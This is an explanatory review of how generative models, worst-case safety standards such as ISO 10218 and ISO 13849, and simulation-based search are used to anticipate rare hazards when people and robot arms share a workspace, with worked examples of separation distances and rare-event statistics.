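# Generative models for anticipating hazards in human-robot collaboration

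## Shared workspaces, their hazards and the level of safety required

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot share a space, and often a task, at the same time. In a factory, the robot is usually an arm with a gripper, a welder or another tool at its end, and the person loads parts, inspects them or takes a finished piece out of the gripper. For most of the history of industrial robots, a fence kept the two apart. Removing the fence lets the person do the fiddly part of a job while the robot does the repetitive part, but it also puts the person's hands and head within reach of a moving arm.

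Engineers have little data for anticipating hazards in shared workspaces, because accidents that injure people are rare and nobody can stage them with real people. This is why they are interested in generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data and can draw new samples from it. Researchers use these models to generate dangerous test scenarios, forecast how people and robots will move, estimate how uncertain those forecasts are, and list hazards in words. All of these uses have to fit into older safety engineering methods, which work with braking distances and failure rates.

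Safety engineering distinguishes between hazard and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl et al., 2025) adopts a formal definition from 1981 in which risk is a set of triplets ⟨s, p, x⟩, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. An assessor can therefore go wrong by misjudging a scenario's probability, misjudging its consequence, or leaving it off the list. Omissions are the hardest to notice, because estimating p and x more carefully for the listed scenarios doesn't reveal a missing one.

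### How people get hurt

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) sort most known hazards of robot cells into three groups: impacts, trapping and failing equipment. The impact group includes dangerous workpieces as well as unexpected movements of the arm. They analysed a cell at a British company where an operator, a fixed arm and a spot welder work together around a shared bench. The hazards they list for that cell include the arm colliding with the operator and sparks from the welder, which can injure someone even while the arm stands still.

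The longest record of robot-related deaths comes from the United States. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries and confirmed 41 such deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot made direct contact with the victim while moving under its own power. Of the 41 deaths, 25 were coded as "caught in or compressed by equipment or objects" and only 5 as "struck by". Clamping therefore kills far more often than impact among the heavy, traditional robots that dominate these records.

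At least 24 of the 41 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Layne could identify the kind of maintenance in 17 cases, 12 of which involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The earlier investigations he summarises include two cases in which a machine restarted unexpectedly while a worker was doing a task the workspace was not laid out for. One worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the injection-moulding machine began its next cycle. Another was pulling debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker.

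Nonfatal injuries follow a different pattern. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. In 301 of them, an object or equipment struck a person; in 165, a person struck against something; and in 144, a person was caught or compressed. Strains and falls made up much of the rest. About 85% of the claims involved only medical costs and at most a week off work, but six claims for permanent total disability accounted for nearly half of the total cost. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in a national set of severe injuries. The 54 accidents involving stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso.

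These records can't show whether the newer fenceless cells are safer than the old caged ones. Suresh and colleagues coded three quarters of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but they worked from accounts of one to three sentences, and in 55% of claims they could not determine whether the robot stood in a cage. Yearly claims fell by about half over the two decades, which is encouraging, but the counts don't give an injury rate without the hours people spent beside robots. Brief accident descriptions also contain no hand trajectories or joint angles, so nobody can fit a model of human motion to them or to the 41 death records.

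### Limiting the contact or keeping the distance

Two protections do most of the work in fenceless cells. Power and force limiting permits contact and caps how hard it can be. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot early enough that a moving arm never reaches the person. (A third arrangement, hand-guided control, has the operator steer the arm directly.)

Power and force limiting starts from the body. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, a 2025 paper on robot motion planning, sets out the method, the robot may touch a person at non-zero speed as long as the kinetic energy transferred stays below a threshold. The calculation treats the body region as a spring with stiffness k and a maximum tolerable force F_max, so the most energy it may absorb is F_max²/2k. If the effective masses of the robot and the body region are m_r and m_h,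 the energy available in the collision is ½μv², where v is their relative speed and μ = m_r·m_h/(m_r + m_h). Setting the two equal gives the speed limit:

v_max = F_max / √(kμ)

The arm must move very slowly if it could hit a stiff body region with a low force limit, such as the head. The formula also assumes that the body part can recoil, which is often false. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the rules distinguish transient contact, in which the arm pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps one that cannot. Force and pressure have separate limits, and the pressure limits matter most at sharp edges. A padded arm may be harmless at a speed where the sheet-metal part in its gripper would cut someone.

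Speed and separation monitoring avoids these questions by preventing the contact. Its central quantity is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

As an example, a worker loads parts beside a robot arm. In 90% of cycles the worker's hand goes to a tray, in 9.9% to a second bin, and in 0.1% under the arm to pick up a dropped part. The worker approaches at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1.0 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then stops in 0.3 s at constant deceleration.

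| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C + Z | C: how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. Z: uncertainty in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.20 m |
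| S | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

S_h, the person's own movement, makes up more than half of the 1.09 m. It assumes that the worker might head straight for the arm at any moment. The speed used to calculate it is also a convention. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, gives 1.6 m/s as the walking speed in the October 2025 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for placing safeguards. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that the constant for a reaching hand or arm is 2.0 m/s, which would raise S_h to 0.80 m and the total to 1.25 m. The example keeps 1.6 m/s, but in practice an assessor would have to justify that choice for a worker who mostly moves their hands.

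Some research papers assume even lower human speeds. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum of 0.8 m/s, based on the size of its workspace. With the paper's other values (a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 s, a stopping time of 0.15 s and 0.12 m of allowances) and constant deceleration, the required separation distance is about 0.35 m. Restoring the human speed to 1.6 m/s increases it to about 0.53 m. The assumed human speed is therefore the first thing to check in claims that a system works safely at close range.

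The robot's values in the formula also change, because wear, payload and heat affect how quickly an arm stops. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which reaction time grows by 60 ms, the available braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s² and the uncertainty allowance grows by 0.10 m. The required distance rises by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, with weaker braking alone accounting for 0.70 m of the increase. In the loading cell, increasing the stopping time from 0.3 s to 0.4 s would raise the required distance from 1.09 m to 1.30 m.

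### How often the stop may fail

A correct distance does not protect people if the scanner, the controller or the brake fails. A safety function is a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as the protective stop. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades the reliability of these functions in performance levels (PL) from a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) states that collaborative applications commonly aim for PL d, which corresponds to a PFH_D of at least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶.

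A cell that runs 2,000 hours a year at the upper limit would have one dangerous failure every 500 years on average, and a thousand such cells would have two a year in total. Not every failure would injure someone, since a person also has to be in the wrong place at that moment.

The dropped part shows what this requires of any forecast. If a cycle lasts 30 seconds, the worker completes 120 cycles an hour and reaches under the arm 0.12 times an hour, or about once a shift. A controller that kept the arm at full speed on the assumption that the hand always goes to the tray or the second bin would be right in 99.9% of cycles, but it would leave the worker unprotected 0.12 times an hour, which is 120,000 times the upper limit for PL d. Accuracy that is considered excellent in machine learning can therefore miss a safety requirement by five orders of magnitude. Whether the law lets a learned model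 perform a safety function at all is a separate question.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in February 2025, but much of the literature still cites the older rules. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the finished application. The 2011 edition required PL d for all robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that Part 1 now has two classes. Class I robots, with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s, need only PL b. All others are Class II and need PL d. The arm in the loading cell is in Class II because it moves at 1.0 m/s.

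Part 2 sets performance levels (PL) separately for each safety function. IBF Solutions lists defaults of PL d for the protective stop and reduced-speed monitoring, and PL c for the emergency stop. Designers may depart from a default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing these values as informative (guidance only), but the contents list in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) marks the annex on safety-function performance as normative (binding). PL d therefore remains the right benchmark for a protective stop, even though the blanket rule no longer applies.

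Part 2 now incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification that first set out collaborative operation in detail. It covers the separation distance in a normative annex and the contact limits in an informative one. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" because it considers collaboration a property of the application, not of the robot alone. The same kind of application can be harmless when the gripper holds a box of tissues and dangerous when it holds a hot metal bolt. In September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the Machinery Directive requirements that they cover.

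### What the worst case costs

A fixed distance based on the worst case is easy to check, but it wastes time. If the worker in the loading cell stands 0.80 m from the arm, the formula caps the arm at about 0.65 m/s, regardless of where the worker's hand is going. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German integrators, the firms that build such cells. In it, 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

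Shrinking the protective field (the floor area in which a person's presence stops the robot) avoids repeated stops when people are merely walking past, but the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder. In the loading cell, halving the arm's speed to 0.5 m/s would cut the required distance from 1.09 m to 0.69 m. The best compromise depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the cell is commissioned.

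Bajrami and colleagues mounted cameras in two working cells, recorded where people went over several shifts, and replayed those tracks against candidate safety fields to count the stops that each would have caused. For one cell, they could reduce the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. This result is only an indication, because it comes from two cells and the underlying data are under non-disclosure agreements. The gain came from a one-off change of settings, without forecasting what a particular person was about to do. Thumm and colleagues attribute the larger waste to assuming worst-case human motion at all times, an assumption that a forecast could in principle relax.

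Designers have to plan for foreseeable misuse as well as normal behaviour. The scope of Part 2 includes misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, and Hartmann and colleagues list the same principle among the additions to Part 1. Most workplaces forbid reaching under a moving arm for a dropped part, but anyone who has watched a few shifts would expect it to happen. The deaths during unjamming and sensor cleaning were similar, in that a person dealt with a small interruption the quick way. Such scenarios stay in the assessment even when they are improbable, because the consequence may be a crushed hand or worse.

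Someone has to think of a hazardous scenario before it can be assessed, and at present that depends mainly on experience. Katranis and colleagues cite earlier work in which Huck and others argue that expert judgement is hard to apply to human-robot collaboration, partly because the field is young and partly because people are difficult to predict. Integrators therefore have two reasons to want anticipation. A system that could tell whether a worker was reaching for the tray or under the arm might run fast when the reach was for the tray and stop otherwise. A method that could identify a dropped part as a possible hazard before it happened would fill a gap in the list of scenarios.

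Recording normal work won't reliably fill that gap, because the reach under the arm is rare. It falls in the tail of the distribution, where most dangerous events lie and data are scarcest. If each cycle is independent, an engineer who films 300 cycles of the loading task has a 74% chance of never seeing that reach.

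## How the main families of generative models work

*Uncertainty-aware Probabilistic 3D Human Motion Forecasting via Invertible Networks* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how early work forecast human motion with regression rather than a generative model. Researchers trained a network to predict a single continuation from the last few frames of a person's movement, minimising the squared error. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, and in the loading cell that average can be a place where the hand never goes.

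Suppose the tray is 0.4 m to the worker's left, the second bin is 0.4 m to the right, and the two reaches look the same at first. Leaving the dropped part aside, about 90% of reaches go left and 10% go right, so the average endpoint is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32 m to the left. A robot that avoided that point might pass over the second bin, 0.72 m away, where the hand goes in one cycle out of ten. If the worker used both places equally often, the forecast would be halfway between them and wrong every time.

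A generative model samples from the distribution instead of returning its average. Of 50 sampled reaches, about 45 would end at the tray and 5 at the second bin, and the chance that all 50 miss the second bin is only 0.5%. The robot can then plan around both places. Sampling helps much less with the reach under the arm. Even if the model gives that reach exactly the right probability, it will appear in only 5% of batches of 50, and about 3,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

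### The five families

Below, x is one recorded reach, stored as a list of joint positions over about a second, and z is random noise.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, has two networks. The encoder turns a reach x into a distribution q(z|x) over short codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into a distribution over reaches, p(x|z). Training maximises

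E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another, to keep the codes close to a simple distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. To generate a new reach, the software samples z from that Gaussian and runs the decoder once, which is fast. The objective is a lower bound on log p(x) because the exact value requires an integral over all codes that nobody can compute in practice.

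Generative adversarial networks (GANs) do without a likelihood. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator G, which turns noise into an example, against a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an example is real:

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

With unlimited capacity and data, the best generator reproduces the data distribution, and the discriminator's best output is ½ everywhere. Sampling takes one pass through G. The model has no explicit density, so it can generate reaching motions but can't calculate how probable a given one is.

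Normalizing flows provide that number. A flow is an invertible function T that warps simple noise u into data, x = T(u). Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, give the training objective, which is to maximise the average of

log p(x) = log p_u(T⁻¹(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹. The determinant accounts for stretching: where T spreads the noise over a larger volume, the density falls. A sample needs one pass through T and a density needs one pass through its inverse, and some designs make one direction much slower than the other. Invertibility also restricts the architecture, since u must have as many dimensions as x.

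Diffusion models start from noise and remove it gradually. During training, the software mixes a reach with Gaussian noise ε in varying amounts, x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. A network ε_θ then estimates the noise. The simplified objective from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) is to minimise

E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

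*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a diffusion model is ordinary supervised regression, with a known target because the training software added the noise itself. To draw a sample, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often hundreds or thousands of times. Flow matching, a close relative, trains a network to predict the velocity x − z along the straight line from a noise point z to a data point x, then follows the predicted velocities from noise to data.

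Autoregressive models cut the data into a sequence of small pieces, or tokens, and predict each from those before it. The chain rule of probability makes the product of these predictions equal to the probability of the whole sequence, so training minimises

−Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Transformers are the usual architecture for models that generate a sequence one token at a time. They use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the earlier ones. Language models are transformers trained on text, but tokens can also encode joint positions. Generating each token takes one pass through the model, so longer outputs take more time.

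### Why small steps matter

Diffusion and flow matching also minimise a squared error, but the average they predict is only of the direction in which to move a sample next, so they don't return the useless average reach. From pure noise, that direction points between the tray and the second bin. After a small step, a sample slightly nearer the tray has a new average direction that points more towards the tray, and over many steps the samples separate. If the software takes one large step instead, it returns the average reach again.

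Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching*, measured how often samples land where the target has no data, using a one-dimensional target with two clusters of unequal size. The share was 4.09% with 4 steps, 1.27% with 16 and 0.51% with 2,000. Their method has the network make several attempts at each training example, each with a different random code, and corrects only the closest attempt, so that different codes come to produce different clusters. This reduced the share at 4 steps to 0.41%.

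Lin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SubFlow*, found a worse failure in a one-step model, which concentrated on the larger clusters and put other samples in the gaps between them. They argue that averaging biases the model towards common outcomes, and that extra steps only follow the biased directions more faithfully. This seems too strong, because in theory the exact average velocities reproduce every cluster in its right proportion, and in their own toy experiment the ordinary model covered all four clusters when it took 100 steps. The missing variety they report on images is more likely to come from the model learning the velocities imperfectly. Whatever the cause, speeding up a sampler to fit a robot's control loop could lose the rarer reaches, so developers need to check afterwards that the sampler still produces them.

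### What safety work needs from a model

| Family | Cost of one sample | Probability density | Coverage of modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | One decoder pass | Lower bound | Good, but samples less realistic |
| GAN | One generator pass | None | Poor |
| Normalizing flow | One pass through T | Exact | Good, but samples less realistic |
| Diffusion | Tens to thousands of passes | Bound, or a numerical estimate at extra cost | Good with many steps |
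| Autoregressive | One pass per token | Exact for the token sequence | Good in principle |

A mode is a cluster of similar outcomes, such as reaches to the tray. For the first four families, the coverage entries follow *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (Xiao, Kreis and Vahdat, 2021), which compared image generators. These entries describe tendencies, so a well-built GAN may cover more modes than a carelessly built VAE. The entry for autoregressive models is based on their training objective, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything in its training data.

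A density lets software score a particular movement, such as the path the hand is taking now. With samples alone, software has to estimate the probability of a reach under the arm by drawing many samples and counting how often one occurs. Estimating a probability of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 draws. Even with a density, computing the probability that the hand enters the space under the arm usually requires sampling, because it is a sum over every path that leads there. The probability that a language model assigns to "the worker reaches under the arm" reflects how often people write such things rather than how often workers do them.

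Models with explicit distributions can also lose less accuracy when they draw only a few samples. When Ma and colleagues cut the number of samples from 50 to 5, the average displacement error of their flow-based forecaster rose by 6%, compared with 24% for a diffusion model and 51% for a VAE. The comparison somewhat favors their model, because they deliberately spaced out its samples but drew the other models' samples at random.

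They also timed several forecasters on the same graphics card, each predicting two seconds of movement. The VAE took 95 ms, their flow 195 ms and the diffusion model 3,453 ms, so the diffusion forecast arrived almost a second and a half after the predicted movement had ended. If the protective stop in the loading cell had to wait for a forecast, each extra 0.1 s would add 0.26 m to the separation distance, because the worker and the arm would both keep moving. Waiting 195 ms for the flow would increase the distance from 1.09 m to about 1.60 m. Faster hardware and samplers with fewer steps reduce these times. On small images, Xiao and colleagues made sampling about 2,000 times faster than one earlier diffusion sampler by using a GAN for each of a few large denoising steps.

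All five families can take the robot's plan as an extra input c and learn p(x|c) instead of p(x). *TransFusion* (Tian, Zheng and Liang, 2023) feeds a person's past motion into a diffusion model as additional tokens, and a planned arm path could be added the same way. But if the arm followed the same path in every recorded cycle, the recordings contain no evidence of how the worker responds to a different one, so the model's prediction for a new plan is a guess.

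Tian and colleagues warn that overly diverse forecasts can fill most of the shared workspace, leaving the robot with a very cautious path or none at all. Such a forecast is no better than the worst-case assumption it was meant to relax. *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems* (Khan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 103 studies and lists computing time and randomness among the remaining obstacles. Randomness is the easier of the two to deal with because an engineer can fix the random seed to get the same output each time, though that output can still be wrong.

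### Why rare events go missing

Every objective above is an average over the training data, so what a model learns depends on what those data contain. The worker reaches under the arm in 0.1% of loading cycles, so 500 filmed cycles, a little over four hours of work, have a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing no such reach, a 30% chance of containing exactly one, and a 9% chance of containing two or more. A model that matched its recordings perfectly would therefore estimate the probability of that reach as zero, 0.2%, or at least 0.4%, but never the true 0.1%. A single example also doesn't show how such reaches vary, for instance in which hand the worker uses or whether they crouch.

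A model can also fail to generate events that are in its training data. Researchers call this mode dropping, and GANs are especially prone to it. The discriminator judges examples one at a time, so if a generator produces only convincing reaches to the tray, training may do little to make it produce any others. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different noise values to the same output.

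The training objective affects which errors a model makes. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, fitted a single Gaussian to data with several clusters. When they minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the GAN objective, the Gaussian fitted one cluster and missed the rest. When they maximised likelihood, it covered all the clusters but also assigned a lot of probability to the empty space between them. In a robot cell, assigning probability to empty space would cause needless stops, while missing a cluster could leave the arm moving at full speed towards a hand.

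Likelihood is the safer objective in this respect, but it only weakly penalizes errors on events as rare as the dropped part, because it weights each error by how often the event occurs. Suppose one model gives the reach under the arm a probability of one in a million instead of the correct one in a thousand. Its average log-likelihood falls by about 0.006 per cycle. A second model gives that reach the correct probability but puts the tray at 85% instead of 90%, and the second bin at 14.9%. This harmless error lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.011, nearly twice as much, so an engineer who compared the two by average likelihood would choose the model that underestimates the hazard.

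Theis and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which they mix a good model with a useless one so that 99% of samples come from the useless one. This lowers the log-likelihood of an image by at most log 100, or 4.61, while differences between real models on small images can be in the thousands.

Better scores solve only part of the problem. Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that every such rule can miss arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour. Their theorem concerns limiting properties, such as how quickly the probability of ever faster hand movements falls towards zero. The frequency of a defined event like the dropped-part reach is measurable in principle, but *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)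 cautions that evaluating rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists. A test set of another 500 cycles has the same 61% chance of containing no dropped-part reach, and without one it can't show that a model left the event out.

The tail therefore includes both unusual actions and extreme values of ordinary actions, and a method that helps with one may not help with the other. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) tested diffusion models that replace Gaussian noise with heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme values more often. On an image set whose largest class was ten times the size of its smallest, these models were worse than a standard diffusion model at recovering the rare classes.

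A model can also generate realistic samples in the wrong proportions. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating generative flows through regional probability matching*, divided the starting noise into regions whose probabilities match those of regions of the data, and trained the flow on pairs of noise and data samples from matching regions. On images with a 100-to-1 imbalance between classes, this cut the error in class frequencies by 49% compared with random pairing, but did not clearly improve the variety of samples within the rarest classes. In a simpler test of the same idea, the rarest modes had a probability of 2%, twenty times that of the dropped-part reach.

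Guidance, a common setting in image generators, makes the problem worse. It improves each sample's appearance by pushing it towards what is typical for the model. When Peng and colleagues increased the guidance on a standard image generator, quality rose and coverage steadily fell. An engineer who tunes a scenario generator until every sample looks plausible may therefore be removing the unusual cases it was meant to generate.

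### Adding what the recordings lack

Generative models can still be useful for rare hazards, because they can learn from more than recordings of normal work. Conditioning, which gives the model facts about the situation as inputs, is often the easiest addition. Suppose parts fall in 0.2% of cycles and the worker reaches under the arm for half of them. The reach occurs in 0.1% of all cycles, but in 50% of those where a part has fallen. An engineer can lock the arm, drop a part 100 times and record about 50 reaches. Capturing that many by filming normal work would take about 50,000 cycles, or more than 400 hours. A model that takes "part on the floor" as an input can learn from the staged trials. However, people may behave differently when they know the arm is locked, and someone must first identify a dropped part as a situation to test.

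Physical constraints don't depend on recorded examples. A hand can't pass through the bench or travel further than the person's arm and body allow, so software can discard impossible samples and limit extreme ones. The separation formula already relies on such constraints, so it covers a reach under the robot's arm that nobody has recorded.

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the largest observations. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes how it supports principled extrapolation beyond the range of the data. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Radial Tail Repair*, apply it to a trained diffusion or flow model, rescaling the most extreme samples so that their sizes match the target distribution. Such methods could help estimate how much faster a hand might move than in the fastest recorded reach, but they can't produce a different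 kind of motion, such as turning reaches to the tray into reaches under the arm.

Written descriptions of accidents can supply the missing action. A language model trained on accident reports, such as Layne's account of a death during debris clearing, may list a similar event for the loading cell even though the camera never recorded one. Text mainly helps with the scenario in the triplet of scenario, probability and consequence. The probability has to come from another source, such as a count of how often parts fall.

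Reweighting makes the model train on dangerous examples more often than they occur. If the 500 cycles contain one reach under the arm and the software draws it 100 times as often as the others, it makes up about a sixth of the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) has a similar aim and adjusts a trained model with a penalty based on the average of its worst outcomes. Reweighting suits a generator of test scenarios, which should produce many dangerous cases. A forecaster trained the same way would predict the reach far too often unless the engineer corrected for the weights afterwards. Repeating one example can also make the model memorize that one movement. In the 61% of cases where the recordings contain no such reach, there is nothing to reweight, and the engineer has to stage one, simulate one or take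 one from an accident report.

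## Finding rare dangerous scenarios in simulation

A simulated worker can reach under a moving robot arm thousands of times without anyone getting hurt. But even a short task allows more variations in the worker's behavior than a computer can run, so an engineer has to choose which ones to simulate. Search algorithms are an older way of choosing than learned scenario generators. They need no training data, and they are the baseline that a learned generator has to beat.

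### Searching through a worker's mistakes

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes a worker's behaviour as a sequence of actions plus motion parameters. In its example, the worker fetches parts from a storage station and puts them in front of a fixed arm, which processes them and loads them onto a driverless vehicle. The worker has four possible actions (walk to the other station, pick up, wait, put down) and takes six steps per cycle, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. The parameters are the walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the worker puts the part. Trying only five values of each parameter gives 4,096 × 5³ = 512,000 behaviours.

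Most of these sequences are impossible. A worker can't put down a part before picking it up, for instance. A model of the workflow that records which actions are possible at each point cuts the 4,096 sequences to 266.

The software then ranks the remaining sequences by error distance, the smallest number of basic mistakes that turns the intended sequence into the one under test. A basic mistake is adding an action, skipping one, replacing one with another, or swapping two neighbouring actions. If a worker is meant to put the part down and then wait, but waits first, the resulting sequence has distance 1. If there isn't time to simulate every sequence, the software starts with those that have the smallest distances, because people seldom make several mistakes in one cycle.

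During each run, a risk metric r scores every moment:

- r = 0 if the robot moves slower than a chosen threshold, typically 250 mm/s
- r = e^(−d) if it moves faster and is a distance d from the worker
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it moves faster and touches the worker with force F, where F_max is the limit for that part of the body

A gap of 0.5 m scores 0.61 and a gap of 0.1 m scores 0.90, while any contact at speed scores more than 1. A run's score is the highest value reached during the run. Huck and colleagues counted a behaviour as hazardous if it scored above 1.7, which means a collision at more than 70% of the force limit.

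The search uses part of its budget to simulate each sequence with normal parameters, and the rest to adjust walking speed and part position in the highest-scoring sequences to make them more hazardous. The researchers deliberately built safety flaws into the cell and ran each version of the search ten times. The table gives the average number of hazardous behaviours found.

| Simulation runs | Random search | Riskiest sequences first | Sequences drawn in proportion to risk |
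|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 26.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 |

Guided search beat random search only with the larger budget, and only in its strict form, probably because of how the budget was split. With 300 runs, the first pass covered 180 of the 266 sequences and left 120 runs for making them more dangerous. With 500 runs, it covered all 266 and left 234. The random search drew from the same 266 sequences, so the comparison measures the benefit of prioritising but not the benefit of the workflow check, which may well be larger.

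In the loading cell, the reach under the arm would be a single added action with an error distance of 1, so the search would try it early. But this works only if the engineer included "reach under the arm" among the possible actions. The worker in the 2021 example could not stray from the normal walking path. Huck and colleagues stress that their method can find violations but can't guarantee safety. They also didn't run an exhaustive search for comparison, so nobody knows how many hazardous behaviours all three versions missed.

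### Workers who try to get hurt

Smaller building blocks make the engineer less likely to leave out an action that leads to a hazard. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) gave a simulated worker six ways of walking and six upper-body postures, or 36 combinations. Each sequence had eight steps of 200 ms, with one combination per step, so there were 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences. Adding arm movements would have multiplied that number, so the software instead checked at each step whether the worker could touch the robot from the current posture, including by reaching around a barrier.

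Monte Carlo tree search chose the actions. It builds a tree of the sequences tried so far and returns more often to branches that led to danger, while still trying new ones. The software rewarded any contact that could exceed the force limits and penalised sequences that ended safely, with larger penalties for safer sequences.

People who had not worked on the method built six test workplaces, each with one planted flaw. In one, a pressure-sensitive mat stopped the robot when someone stood in front of the cell, but the worker could walk around the mat and reach in behind the fence. In another, a speed limit made contact harmless only while the gripper was empty, because it was set without accounting for the weight of the workpiece.

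Each method had ten attempts at each workplace, with up to 320 sequences per attempt. Tree search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 attempts and random search in 7 of 60. This difference could be due to chance (a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.06), but tree search also needed 28% to 65% fewer sequences on average in all six workplaces. Random search did well partly because each workplace had a flaw that a person could reach within 1.6 seconds.

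The one miss by tree search shows a general weakness of searches guided by a danger score. The search settled on a collision that had a high danger score but stayed below the force limit, and it never found a worse collision nearby. In a cell with several hazards, a search may likewise keep reporting the same one.

### Searching for variety

Quality-diversity search addresses this by looking for many different failures at once. Nikolaidis (2024) describes the method in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*. The engineer picks a few features that should vary, such as the distance between objects, and divides their range into a grid called an archive. Each grid cell keeps the worst scenario found so far with that combination of features. The software makes new scenarios by altering stored ones, simulates them, and replaces a stored scenario whenever a new one in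 the same grid cell is worse. In the loading cell, the features might be the height of the worker's hand and the speed of the robot arm, and the finished archive would show which combinations of the two make the protective stop fail.

Random sampling covers such a map poorly. When software places objects at random, the average distance between them is nearly always close to its expected value, so very crowded and very sparse layouts hardly ever appear.

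The main constraint is simulation time. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which a person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them. The robot's software infers which package the person is heading for and sends the arm to a different one. Each scenario is a set of positions for the three packages, and it counts as worse the longer the person and robot take to finish, up to a limit of 100 seconds. Simulating one scenario takes a couple of minutes.

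To save time, Bhatt and colleagues trained a neural network as a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulator. It predicts where the person and the arm will spend their time, then uses that to predict the finishing time and the archive features. The quality-diversity search runs on these predictions. The simulator then checks a selection of the results, and the software retrains the surrogate on the simulator's output. Only 2–4% of the predictions fall in exactly the right cell of the archive, but they are usually close, and the selected scenarios are varied when the simulator runs them.

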